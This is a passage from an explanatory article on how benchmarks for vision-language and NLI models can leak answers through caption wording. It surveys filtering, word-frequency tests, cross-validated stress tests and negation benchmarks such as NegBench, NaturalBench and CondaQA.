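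Filtering improved the models that Li and colleagues trained. On MagicBrush, a test with two captions and two images per item, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.6% before training, 83.0% after training on the unfiltered captions and 87.3% after training on the filtered ones. Training on an equally small random sample of the unfiltered captions gave 83.1%, so the gain didn't come from the size of the training set. BERT's 56.4% is less reassuring, since SugarCrepe's history suggests that a different text-only model might find cues that BERT missed.

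### Matching word frequencies in VALSE

Builders can also prevent cues while they write the captions. For *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) tried to make each word about as common in false captions as in true ones. Their benchmark covers existence, plurals, counting, spatial relations, actions and pronouns.

For plurals, they needed to turn "some flowers" into a false singular. "A flower" would still be true, because a vase with some flowers in it also has a flower in it. "Exactly one flower" is false, but if "exactly one" occurred only in false captions, it would reveal which captions were false. They therefore put a quantifier in both captions, and changed singular to plural in half of the cases and plural to singular in the other half.

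For spatial relations, a language model suggested the new preposition. When an item changed "on" to "under", for example, the researchers looked for another that changed "under" to "on". They also dropped captions with poor grammar scores and had three people check each item. They kept the 87.7% of items for which at least two of the three agreed that only the true caption fitted the picture.

GPT-2 scored close to 50% on plurals and on two of the three counting tests, but not on relations or actions:

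| Part of VALSE | GPT-2, without the image | CLIP, with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 51.9% | 56.2% |
| Spatial relations | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| Replaced actions | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Swapped participants | 76.9% | 68.6% |

Matching word frequencies doesn't remove every cue from the captions with swapped participants. The true and false captions contain the same words, so the frequencies match perfectly, but the combination of words in "A ball throws a tennis player" is still absurd. Better language models reject such captions more easily, and LLaMA2-13B scored 85.1% on this part in Udandarao and colleagues' tests.

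One of the counting tests has a cue by design, to catch models that favour small numbers. Its true captions all have numbers of four or more, and its false ones have numbers from zero to three. A rule that always picks the larger number would score 100%.

### Repeated checks in HNC

Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023), in *HNC*, used a text-only model to improve the rules for writing captions instead of deleting items. A program filled in the same templates for true and false captions, using scene graphs, so there was no difference in style between human and machine. After each change to the rules, they trained BERT to label the captions without the images:

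| Rule for choosing the false word | BERT's score |
|---|---|
| Anything else in the same scene | about 70% |
| Must fit each neighbouring word, going by the scene graphs | about 66% |
| The same, but common words chosen more often | about 58% |
| The whole combination must occur in the scene graphs | about 57% |

The original rule produced captions such as "the man is eating a couch". Requiring words to fit their neighbours prevented this, but the rule could still combine "dog drinks" and "drinks beer" into "dog drinks beer". The largest improvement came from matching frequencies. "To the left of" and "to the right of" are by far the most common relations in the scene graphs, so choosing evenly among all relations had made rare ones too common in false captions.

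This approach has an advantage over deletion because no model can use a relation's frequency as a cue once that relation is equally common in true and false captions, regardless of which model the builders used for the check. However, the strictest rule limits which captions the program can write. If the scene graphs include a man eating pizza and a woman eating pasta but no man eating pasta, the program will never write that a man is eating pasta.

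Some bias remained, and it varied by caption type. BERT scored 65.5% on captions that count objects and 62.0% on those that describe an object's attribute. Dönmez and colleagues attribute the counting result partly to knowledge of the world. For example, a living room usually has one sofa, so a caption with a different number looks suspicious. BERT scored only 54.1% and 55.5% on the two types that say whether an object exists, where the builders had used "no" and "at least one" equally often in true and false captions.

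The check also doesn't detect captions that are labelled false but are actually true. Scene graphs omit many relations, and a driver who is inside a bus may also be next to something the caption mentions. When Dönmez and colleagues left out their safeguards against such mistakes, BERT's score hardly changed (57.4% instead of 57.6%), because these wrong labels don't make a sentence sound odd.

For the final test, 19 people wrote 3,201 captions for 100 images, choosing false details that were as plausible as the true ones. BERT scored 53.1% on these. But it had trained only on the program's captions, so it could not have learned the new writers' habits. The same was true of the blind model that IndoNLI tested on its experts' sentences.

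## How can a designer find shortcuts before release, and which ones are defects?

SugarCrepe's filter worked against the two models its builders chose, but other text-only models could still answer many of the remaining items. A designer can catch more shortcuts before release by running several checks, starting with a word count. These checks also find links between words and answers that may not be defects.

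### Counting each word by label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test whether chance could explain how often a word occurs with a given label. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of true and false captions. A word with no link to the answer should then be in a false caption about half the time. Now suppose that "not" occurs in 400 captions, 280 of them false. The test statistic is

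z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p̂ is the observed share of false captions (280 ÷ 400 = 0.7), p₀ is the expected share (0.5) and n is the number of captions with the word. The denominator is √(0.25 ÷ 400) = 0.025, so

z = 0.2 ÷ 0.025 = 8

Without a link, z would exceed 1.6 about 5% of the time and would practically never reach 8.

A designer who tests thousands of words will find some that pass a lenient threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. In the caption example, a word that occurs 400 times would reach this threshold if at least 250 of those occurrences were in false captions. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 5,250 would be enough. A word that occurs fewer than 25 times could never reach it.

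Pointwise mutual information depends only on the share of a word's examples that have a given label, so it misses common words that appear slightly more often with one label. In SNLI, the words with the highest z-scores were "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment. These slight imbalances affected a model trained on SNLI. Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input and compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

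A large z is evidence of a link, but it doesn't measure how much the link helps a model. If the 400 captions with "not" come from a benchmark of 5,000 two-caption items, "not" is in 5.6% of the false captions and 2.4% of the true ones. A model that rejected captions with "not" and otherwise guessed would score only 51.6% on the whole benchmark.

With four times as many items made in the same way, z would double to 16, but this score would stay the same.

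For caption tests, the designer needs to count a word only in items where one caption has it and the other doesn't. A hard negative repeats most of the true caption, so most words occur in both captions of an item, and these shared occurrences can hide a cue. Suppose "giraffe" is in both captions of 1,000 items and only in the true caption of another 40. If the designer counts every occurrence, 1,000 of 2,040 are in false captions, and the z of about −0.9 looks harmless. But in the 40 items where only one caption has the word, it is always the true caption, which gives a z of 6.3.

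### Asking language models to guess

Word counts miss length, word order and implausible combinations. A language model can detect all of these, so the next check is to give current models the captions without the picture.

Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts before releasing *ExAct*, a benchmark of 3,521 questions about videos of skilled activities such as basketball, bike repair and piano playing. Each question has one true comment by an expert and four false ones by GPT-4o. They first dropped questions in which a false comment was less than 80% or more than 120% as long as the true one, or differed from it by more than eight words.

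They then showed the five comments, without the video, to a set of language models and asked which best matched the video. If more than 20% of the models chose the true comment, they removed the question. The threshold is 20% because a random guess among five options is right that often.

The rule is strict and can remove many questions that contain no cue. With five models, two correct guesses are enough to remove a question. If all five guessed independently at random, the rule would remove 26% of the questions. In a two-caption test, the threshold would be 50%, and the same guessing would remove half the questions. Real models don't guess independently, but a designer who uses this rule should still expect to lose some good questions.

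The rule also makes the remaining questions look freer of shortcuts than they are. After five guessing models had filtered the questions, the same models' answers would be right on only 11% of those left, well below chance, because the filter had removed most of their correct guesses. The designer therefore needs to test the final set with other models.

The filter can also reverse a cue. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" from SNLI, for example, would make "no" a sign that the label is not contradiction. Similarly, if the models tended to choose the most fluent comment, the filter would leave the questions where that choice was wrong. SugarCrepe's refinement guarded against this by balancing the items its scorers got right with those they got wrong.

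Yi and colleagues had 16 experts watch the clips and review every question, partly to catch "false" comments that were true of the video. In one of their examples, a player's foot is beside the ball in the true comment and behind it in the false one. Both could describe the same clip, so such a question has to be removed.

### Deleting captions by their words

In *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, Pu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ANetHallu-117K, a dataset of about 117,000 examples, to train a model that judges whether a video clip supports a description. If some words appeared more often in the false captions than in the true ones, the model could learn those words and ignore the clip.

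They began by giving true and false captions the same style. To make the false caption, a language model introduced one error into an accurate caption. A language model then corrected that error while keeping the rest of the wording, and this became the true caption, so both were written by a language model.

Next, they compared how often each word occurred in the two groups. For false captions, the ratio for a word w is

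R(w) = f_false(w) / max( f_true(w), 1 )

where f is the number of occurrences. They listed the 30 words with the highest ratios and divided each ratio by the highest one to get a penalty between 0 and 1. A caption's bias score is the sum of the penalties of the listed words it contains. They removed the 2% of captions with the highest scores, recalculated everything and repeated this for 15 rounds. They did the same for true captions, with the ratio reversed.

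For example, suppose "red" occurs 500 times in false captions and 50 times in true ones, and "twice" occurs 300 and 60 times. The ratios are 10 and 5. If 10 is the highest ratio, the penalties are 1 and 0.5, and a caption with both words scores 1.5.

Recalculating matters because each deletion changes the counts, and words outside the first list can move into a later one. But repeated rounds remove many captions. If each round removes 2% of those left, 15 rounds remove about 26% of the original set.

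The ratio also gives too much weight to rare words. If "tuba" occurs eight times in false captions and never in true ones, its ratio of 8 ranks it above "twice". Its z-score is only 2.8, compared with 12.6 for "twice". A designer could rank words by z-score instead and remove the more useful cues first.

Pu and colleagues warn that cues more complex than single words can remain, so they also trained the judge on examples in which it summarises the clip before it decides. People who checked 400 examples agreed with 97.5% of the "supported by the video" labels but only 78.0% of the "unsupported" labels. Pu and colleagues take the lower agreement as a sign that the false captions are challenging, though some may also be mislabelled.

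### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can guess from what it already knows. It can miss a pattern that the model would learn only by seeing many items from the same benchmark, such as "the caption with 'not' is always false".

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a check for shortcuts called the Test-set Stress-Test. The title is advice for designers before release, not for people training competing models. The method is k-fold cross-validation, which Li and colleagues also used for their BERT filter. The designer splits the test items into folds, usually five, trains a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in all but one, and has it answer the questions in the remaining fold. The designer repeats this with a freshly trained model for each fold until the whole test set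 is covered.

Each item x then has a bias score s(x). For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability that the model gave the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model came. The benchmark's score is the average over all N items:

TsT score = (1/N) Σ s(x)

Subtracting the same model's score before training shows how much it learned from the test set's own patterns. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a small open language model, and got these results:

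| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

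The gains were largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

An ordinary blind test would have missed the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the VSI-Bench questions, both close to guessing, so both benchmarks would have passed. Training raised the score by only 5.4 points on MMStar but by 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

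The opposite happened with MMMU. Training hardly changed Qwen2-7B's score, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably because it had already learned the answers. A designer needs both checks because the stress test's gain excludes what the model had learned beforehand.

These patterns can raise a model's score even if it never trains on the test set. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 new questions about different rooms, then trained a video model on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the video.

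For a caption benchmark, the model would receive both captions without the picture. On CREPE or CC-Neg it should quickly learn to reject captions that contain negation, much as ConCLIP did. The designer has to keep all items about one photograph in the same fold, because otherwise the model can memorise the photograph's true caption from one item and recognise it in another.

The stress test has limits. A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger model might learn more. The bias scores also depend on the model. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious VSI-Bench questions remained in that group. A high score alone is a reason to inspect an item, but a weak reason to delete it.

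They also built a faster version that uses a random forest, a simple classifier, on features such as the type of object in the question. It is less general, but a designer can use it to see what to fix. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can answer questions about their size without the video. A designer could drop these questions or ask about objects that vary more in size.

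### Is every link between a word and the answer a defect?

Gardner and colleagues think so, at least for tests of language understanding. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

p(label | word) = 0.5

for every word. Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader doesn't decide on that basis, because the sentence may be negated or sarcastic. A model that relies on "amazing" has learned how often reviewers use the word, not how words combine to express an opinion. They apply the same standard to "not" in NLI.

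Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that a designer can balance too little or too much, and they leave open whether a right amount exists in between. Balancing single words is too little, as they show with four short reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

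Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. To prevent this, the designer would also have to balance pairs of words. But if "not good" were positive as often as negative, a model could not learn its meaning from the data, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn at all.

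That second problem is less serious for caption tests because the answer depends on the picture, whereas a review's words have to contain the answer. A designer can therefore balance the text completely and still have a test that a model can pass, so the goal is a blind score of 50%. The first problem remains, so designers need more than a word count.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance is undesirable. When people lack information, they rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model that had unlearned all such assumptions would be worse at understanding ordinary language. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer examples, including negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when there isn't enough context.

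This argument works well for training data but less well for tests. Gardner and colleagues say that a system for sorting film reviews benefits from using "amazing", but that the word becomes a problem when the aim is to measure understanding. Similarly, a photo-search model may reasonably rely on the fact that a baby is more likely to be on a bed than on a piano, but a test of whether the model uses the picture shouldn't give it credit for that.

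*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows how hard it would be to meet the standard in ordinary text. In a set of reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", where negation reverses the adjective's meaning, the adjective and the negation are both uninformative about the label only if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain negation. Few writers would produce that balance without being told to, so links between words and labels arise even when nobody has been careless.

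Eisenstein proposes asking whether changing a word would change the correct label. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" will predict a positive review, but changing it to "sushi" leaves the opinion the same, so this is the kind of link to remove. Changing "was" to "wasn't" does alter the opinion. No statistical test can distinguish these cases, so the designer has to know something about the task.

### What this means for "not"

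*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to negation. It defines a word's probability of necessity as the chance that the label changes if someone replaces the word, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that the label appears if someone adds the word to an item with a different label.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. In NLI, "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. In one example, the premise says that a sum of money grows over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" means the hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise. A model therefore has to read both the word and the rest of the sentence.

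In captions, "not" reverses the truth of whatever it applies to. There are four cases for the baby and the laptop:

| | "The baby is reaching for the keys" | "The baby is not reaching for the keys" |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows the baby reaching | True | False |
| The photograph shows the baby not reaching | False | True |

If all four cases are equally common, neither "not" nor the photograph predicts the answer on its own, but the two together determine it. This meets Gardner and colleagues' requirement that no word predict the label, and it keeps the meaning of "not" that Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to learn. CREPE and CC-Neg contain only the top row, in which captions with "not" are always false. The defect is the missing bottom row, in which captions with "not" are true, rather than the use of the word.

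For the benchmark with 280 false and 120 true captions containing "not", a designer can restore the balance by deleting 160 of the false captions or by adding 160 true ones that contain "not". Deleting leaves 240 captions with "not", 40% fewer than before. Adding brings the total to 560, which provides more captions for testing negation, but it takes more work because someone has to find or write captions in which the negation fits the picture.

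Balancing a word doesn't guarantee a fair measure of how much models depend on it. To keep the word but change the label, a designer has to change something else in the sentence or picture, and the model may fail because of that change. Joshi and colleagues show this with another NLI cue, the number of words that premise and hypothesis share. Models tend to take a large overlap as a sign of entailment. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on one set of high-overlap pairs without entailment and 93.6% on another. The first set also required it to understand constructions that were rare in its training data, so the low score there had more than one cause.

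### What deletion costs

Deleting items makes scores less precise. Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question in VSI-Bench and removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, or 54%. A cut of that size widens the 95% margin of error for a right-or-wrong score near 50% from about 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

The deletion made the video more important. The score of the model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of items at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, which is a useful comparison for any designer who deletes items. An automatic method based on the random forest's bias scores widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7.

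However, the filters changed what the benchmark covers by removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the shorter version as a separate benchmark. They did not repeat the stress test on it, and they warn that deleting questions can create new patterns in the answers.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) raise a broader objection to building a test from items that a chosen model gets wrong. They argue that a benchmark is valid only if it covers the full range of skills the task needs. If the chosen model is good at colours, this filtering removes most questions about colour, and the benchmark can no longer show that another model is bad at them. A new model can also get a higher score by making different mistakes from the chosen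 model, even if it makes just as many.

This objection applies most directly to filters that use a model with access to the whole item. Removing items that a blind model can answer is easier to defend, because those items didn't require the picture. But a blind filter can still remove a whole topic if its captions are easy to guess. Gardner and colleagues give the extreme case of "nobody" in SNLI, where nearly every sentence with the word is a contradiction, so a filter might remove the word from the dataset.

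Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured some of these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four text-only test sets, using each of 18 models in turn to decide which items were too easy. The models saw the full text of each item. On MultiNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Chance is about 33%.

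The models' ranking then depended on which model had done the filtering. All but the weakest models dropped several places when the filter was based on the same pretrained model as they were. This also matters for MAC, which counts a caption as a success only if it fools the target model.

People disagreed most about the items left after filtering, and agreement fell further as the filtering model got stronger. Some of these items may be hard, but others are ambiguous or mislabelled. A filter can raise the share of ambiguous or mislabelled items simply by removing other items. For example, if 50 of 1,000 items have wrong labels and the filter removes 600 easy items with correct labels, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 12.5%.

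Editing items can avoid some of these losses. Gardner and colleagues calculate that small edits remove single-word cues if they change the correct label about half the time, though their proof needs assumptions that real edits don't fully meet. Two datasets fit the prediction. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions was still detectably linked to the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words detectably linked to the label as the originals.

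Caption benchmarks usually resemble the film reviews because builders edit true captions only to make them false. If builders also made edits that kept captions true, such as replacing the name of one visible object with that of another, an editor's favourite words would appear in both true and false captions.

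## How can negation be tested without the wording giving the answer away?

A benchmark without negation can't test whether a model understands it. There was good reason to keep "not" out of the false captions in SugarCrepe and MAC, but people use negation when they search for pictures. Alhamoud and colleagues give the examples of a radiologist who wants X-rays with "no evidence of pneumonia" and a safety inspector who looks for "construction sites with no barriers". To test such uses, a designer has to keep negation in the captions but make it useless as a clue to the right answer.

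### Negated captions that are true

The simplest method is to write negated captions that are true about as often as they are false. This isn't hard, because every photograph lacks a great many things. Suppose there is no cat in the photograph of the baby on the bed. The three templates in NegBench then give these captions:

| Template | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | This image includes a laptop | This image includes a cat |
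| Negation | This image does not include a cat | This image does not include a laptop |
| Hybrid | This image includes a laptop but not a cat | This image includes a cat but not a laptop |

Each multiple-choice question in NegBench has four captions, one of them true. Alhamoud and colleagues chose absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a fork for a photograph of a person in a kitchen. For a second version of the test, they used LLaMA 3.1 to reword the captions and make them less uniform. NegBench also includes image searches, videos and X-rays, and has about 79,000 items in total.

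An average score would hide CLIP's weakness on true negated captions. On questions about VOC2007, a set of photographs covering 20 kinds of object, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was an affirmation and 3% when it was a negation. Guessing would give 25%, so CLIP was systematically wrong about negation. It seems to match captions to pictures by the objects they name. If a photograph shows a laptop but no cat, CLIP therefore prefers the false caption "This image does not include a laptop" to the true one, "This image does not include a cat".

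CLIP's overall score is less certain. For questions about COCO photographs, Alhamoud and colleagues report 39.2% in their main results and 16.3% in an appendix, while *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.4%. The reason for the differences is unclear.

NegBench doesn't balance negation perfectly. In 67% of the questions, the right answer is a negation or a hybrid, so it contains a negation marker. Whether this helps a blind model depends on how many wrong answers contain one too. In the paper's sample questions, three of the four captions are negated. If every question were like this, picking one of the negated captions at random would score ⅔ × ⅓ = 22%, and picking the caption without negation would score 33%. The cue would therefore favour captions without negation, but only weakly, whereas picking the caption without negation scores 100% on CREPE's negation items.

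Alhamoud and colleagues also trained CLIP on new captions that mention objects missing from the picture. This raised its score on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 47.3%. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training raised it to 54.4%, though some of that second gain may come from practice with the format. In image search with negated search texts, CLIP ranked the right image in its top five 48.0% of the time before training and 57.8% after training on the new captions. But training on the original captions, without added negation, already gave 54.5%, so some of this gain may not come from the added negation.

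The part of NegBench on chest X-rays has a weaker design. In a control test, medical models chose between two conditions, such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". In the negation test, they chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Two models similar to CLIP did worse on the negation test, BioMedCLIP by 15.8 percentage points and CONCH by 33.2. However, the negated statement is false in the published example, and Alhamoud and colleagues don't report how often negated statements were true. If they were rarely true, a model could learn to score well just by rejecting any statement with "not".

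### The same balance in text

Bruno and Roth (2022) balanced *LawngNLI*, a dataset about US court opinions, so that negation was about equally common under each label. When judges cite an earlier case, they often summarise its point in brackets. Bruno and Roth created entailed pairs by using the summary as the hypothesis and the cited opinion as the premise. Before balancing the dataset, they used a program to turn the summary into a contradiction in a third of the pairs, by adding a negation or removing one that was already there.

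One of the opinions is about the speed limit on a residential street. It entails that the city "did not act affirmatively" to create a risk and contradicts the same sentence without "not". The table gives the share of hypotheses with a common negation word in LawngNLI and in two other collections:

| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawngNLI | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |
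| ContractNLI (contracts) | 28.4% | 39.1% | 1.2% |
| ANLI, with SNLI and MultiNLI | 7.4% | 6.9% | 19.7% |

In ContractNLI, negation is a strong sign that a pair is *not* a contradiction, whereas it usually signals that a pair is one. In LawngNLI, negation is almost useless for predicting the label.

A model given only LawngNLI's hypotheses still scored up to about 55%, compared with 33% for guessing, so balancing negation words left other cues in place. The program's edits may sometimes have made sentences clumsy, so a model could recognise an added "not" even though the word was balanced.

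### Two images for every caption

Pairing images controls for all such cues in the text at once. For example, a second photograph could show the same baby with its hands in its lap, and the model would judge the caption "The baby is not reaching for the laptop keys" for both photographs. The caption is false for the first and true for the second, and the model gets credit only if it is right about both.

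Suppose a blind model accepts this caption with probability p. It can't tell the photographs apart, so p is the same for both. It is right about the second photograph with probability p and about the first with probability 1 − p, which gives

P(both right) = p(1 − p) ≤ ¼

A blind model's expected score peaks at 25% when p = ½, which is pure guessing. A model that rejects every caption with "not" has p = 0 and scores 0. The 25% limit holds however odd or revealing the wording is.

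If the test also includes the caption without "not", the model judges two captions for each of two photographs, which makes four judgements. A model that ignores "not" gets two of the four right. A model that rejects every caption containing "not" but judges the others correctly gets three right, so its ordinary accuracy is 75%. If credit requires all four to be right, both models score 0.

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses this scheme for questions about pictures. It reports one score for getting a question right for both images, another for getting both questions right for one image, and a group score for getting all four answers right. Winoground, an earlier benchmark, has a similar group score for matching two captions with two images. Chance depends on the scheme:

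| What has to be right | Random guessing | Blind model with a fixed preference |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| One question for two images | 25% | 0% |
| Two questions for two images (NaturalBench) | 6.25% | 0% |
| Two captions matched with two images (Winoground) | 16.7% | 0% |

Winoground's chance level is higher than NaturalBench's because one lucky order of its four scores gets every comparison right at once.

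NaturalBench is built from pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP and BLIP-2 had mixed up. ChatGPT wrote questions with a different answer for each photograph, and two people checked every answer. To test whether the wording alone gave away the answers, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of each benchmark's questions and answers, without the pictures, and tested it on the other half. This training raised its score well above chance on six earlier benchmarks, but its score on NaturalBench stayed at chance.

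GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored more than 50 points below people, who scored above 90%. One reason was that models often gave the same answer for both images. These results are from 2024 and don't show how well today's models would do.

Minimal Video Pairs applies the idea to video. Its 55,000 items cover physical events, such as people handling objects or robots at work. Each pair has two nearly identical clips and one question whose answer differs between them. In the baby's case, its fingers might touch the keys in one clip and stop just short in the other. As *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both clips. Nearly identical clips also block solutions based on appearance alone, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes.

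According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best models scored 40.2% and people 92.9%, where chance is 25%. These scores count only pairs in which both clips were answered correctly, so accuracy on single clips can be higher. If a model scoring 40.2% got exactly one clip right in each remaining pair, it was right on about 70.1% of the clips (40.2 + 59.8 ÷ 2). Giving the same answer for both clips in those remaining pairs would produce this result.

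Strict scoring also increases the effect of wrong labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, about 10% of pairs and 19% of groups of four contain at least one wrong label. A model that answers every item in such a pair or group correctly gets no credit for it.

### A second true caption in different words

A designer who has only one image per item can add a second true caption. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 4,757 SugarCrepe items. Mistral 7B reworded the true caption, and two people corrected the results. A model gets credit only if both true captions score higher than the false one. A model that scored captions at random would get credit 33.3% of the time, because each of the three captions would be equally likely to score lowest.

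SugarCrepe++ has no negated captions, but the method works with negation too:

- True: "A baby is reaching for the laptop keys, with no cat on the bed."
- True, in different words: "There isn't a cat on the bed where an infant stretches a hand towards the keyboard."
- False: "A cat is reaching for the laptop keys, with no baby on the bed."

All three captions contain a negation marker. The false caption shares nearly all its words with the first true caption and far fewer with the second. A model that relies only on familiar wording will therefore have trouble ranking both true captions above the false one.

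The second caption changed which models looked good. NegCLIP in this table is a version of CLIP trained on hard negatives:

| Model | Swapped objects, SugarCrepe | Swapped objects, SugarCrepe++ | Replaced relations, SugarCrepe | Replaced relations, SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.2% | 45.2% | 70.5% | 56.3% |
| ALBEF | 63.2% | 28.9% | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| NegCLIP | 75.4% | 55.3% | 74.5% | 52.3% |

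The lower chance level explains some of the drop, but it can't explain why ALBEF beat CLIP on SugarCrepe and lost to it on SugarCrepe++. ALBEF's score on swapped objects in SugarCrepe++ is below chance, so it must often have ranked the false caption above the reworded true one.

This design has a weakness that pairs of images don't have. Two of the three captions mean the same thing, so anyone who sees all three can pick out the false one without the picture. Graduate students whom Dumpala and colleagues asked to do this were right 93% to 98% of the time. CLIP can't make this comparison because it scores each caption separately, but a generative model can if it gets all three captions in one prompt. A designer should therefore have a generative model judge the captions one at a time.

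### Editing a passage and repeating the question

CondaQA, a text-only benchmark from 2022, keeps the question the same and changes the passage. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) describes how crowd workers edited Wikipedia passages that contained negation. One edit rewords the negated statement without changing its meaning, another changes which part of the sentence the negation applies to (its scope), and the third removes the negation. In an example about a baby and a laptop, the question could be "Is the baby trying to touch the laptop?"

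| Version | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baby is sitting on a bed and not reaching for the laptop keys. | No |
| Paraphrase | A baby is sitting on a bed and leaving the laptop keys alone. | No |
| Scope | A baby is not sitting on a bed but is reaching for the laptop keys. | Yes |
| Affirmation | A baby is sitting on a bed and reaching for the laptop keys. | Yes |

The question is always the same and "not" occurs once with each answer, so a model can't use either as a cue. CondaQA has 14,182 question-answer pairs and more than 200 expressions of negation, from "not" to "a lack of" and "uninterested". Checks showed that models could not solve it from the question, the type of edit or the negation word alone.

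The main measure is group consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for all four versions of the passage. UnifiedQA-v2-3B, a question-answering model from that period, answered 73.3% of individual questions correctly, but its group consistency was only 42.2%. Some of this drop is expected, because getting four answers right is harder than getting one right. If the answers were independent, 73.3% accuracy would give a consistency of about 29% (0.733⁴).

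Comparing the edits is more informative, because the model has to get two answers right in each comparison. It was consistent on 72.8% of paraphrases, where it could repeat its answer, but on 55.7% of scope edits and 57.2% of affirmations, which changed the meaning.

Measuring consistency can also show when a gain in accuracy doesn't reflect better handling of negation. Rezaei and Blanco further trained BERT to predict whether the next sentence would contain negation. The smaller version's accuracy on CondaQA rose from 45.4% to 47.2%, but its consistency fell from 3.4% to 2.7%. The larger version's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.8%, and its consistency rose from 3.6% to 8.4%.

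### Wrong answers that also contain "not"

Another option is to put negation in the wrong answers as well as the right one. In So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, a model reads a sentence and has to find its exact negation among four options. With the baby caption as the original sentence, the options could be:

- Standard negation (correct): "A baby is not sitting on a bed or not reaching for the laptop keys."
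- Local negation: "A baby is sitting on a bed and not reaching for the laptop keys."
- Contradiction: "A baby is sitting on a sofa and reaching for the laptop keys."
- Paraphrase: "An infant on a bed is stretching towards the keys of a laptop."

The correct option follows from logic, because the original sentence joins two claims with "and" and is therefore false if either claim is false. Like the correct option, the local negation is false whenever the original is true. But it isn't the exact opposite of the original, since both are false if the baby is reaching for the keys from the floor.

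The correct option and the local negation typically both contain a negation marker. A model that picks a marked option at random would therefore score about 50%, and doing better requires working out what the "not" applies to.

Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 46.4%, slightly worse than that rule, and 74% of its errors were local negations. After training on 3,772 sentences paired with their correct negations, it scored 77.1%, and local negations made up 87% of the remaining errors. The model had mostly stopped choosing contradictions and paraphrases, but it still had trouble with the scope of negation.

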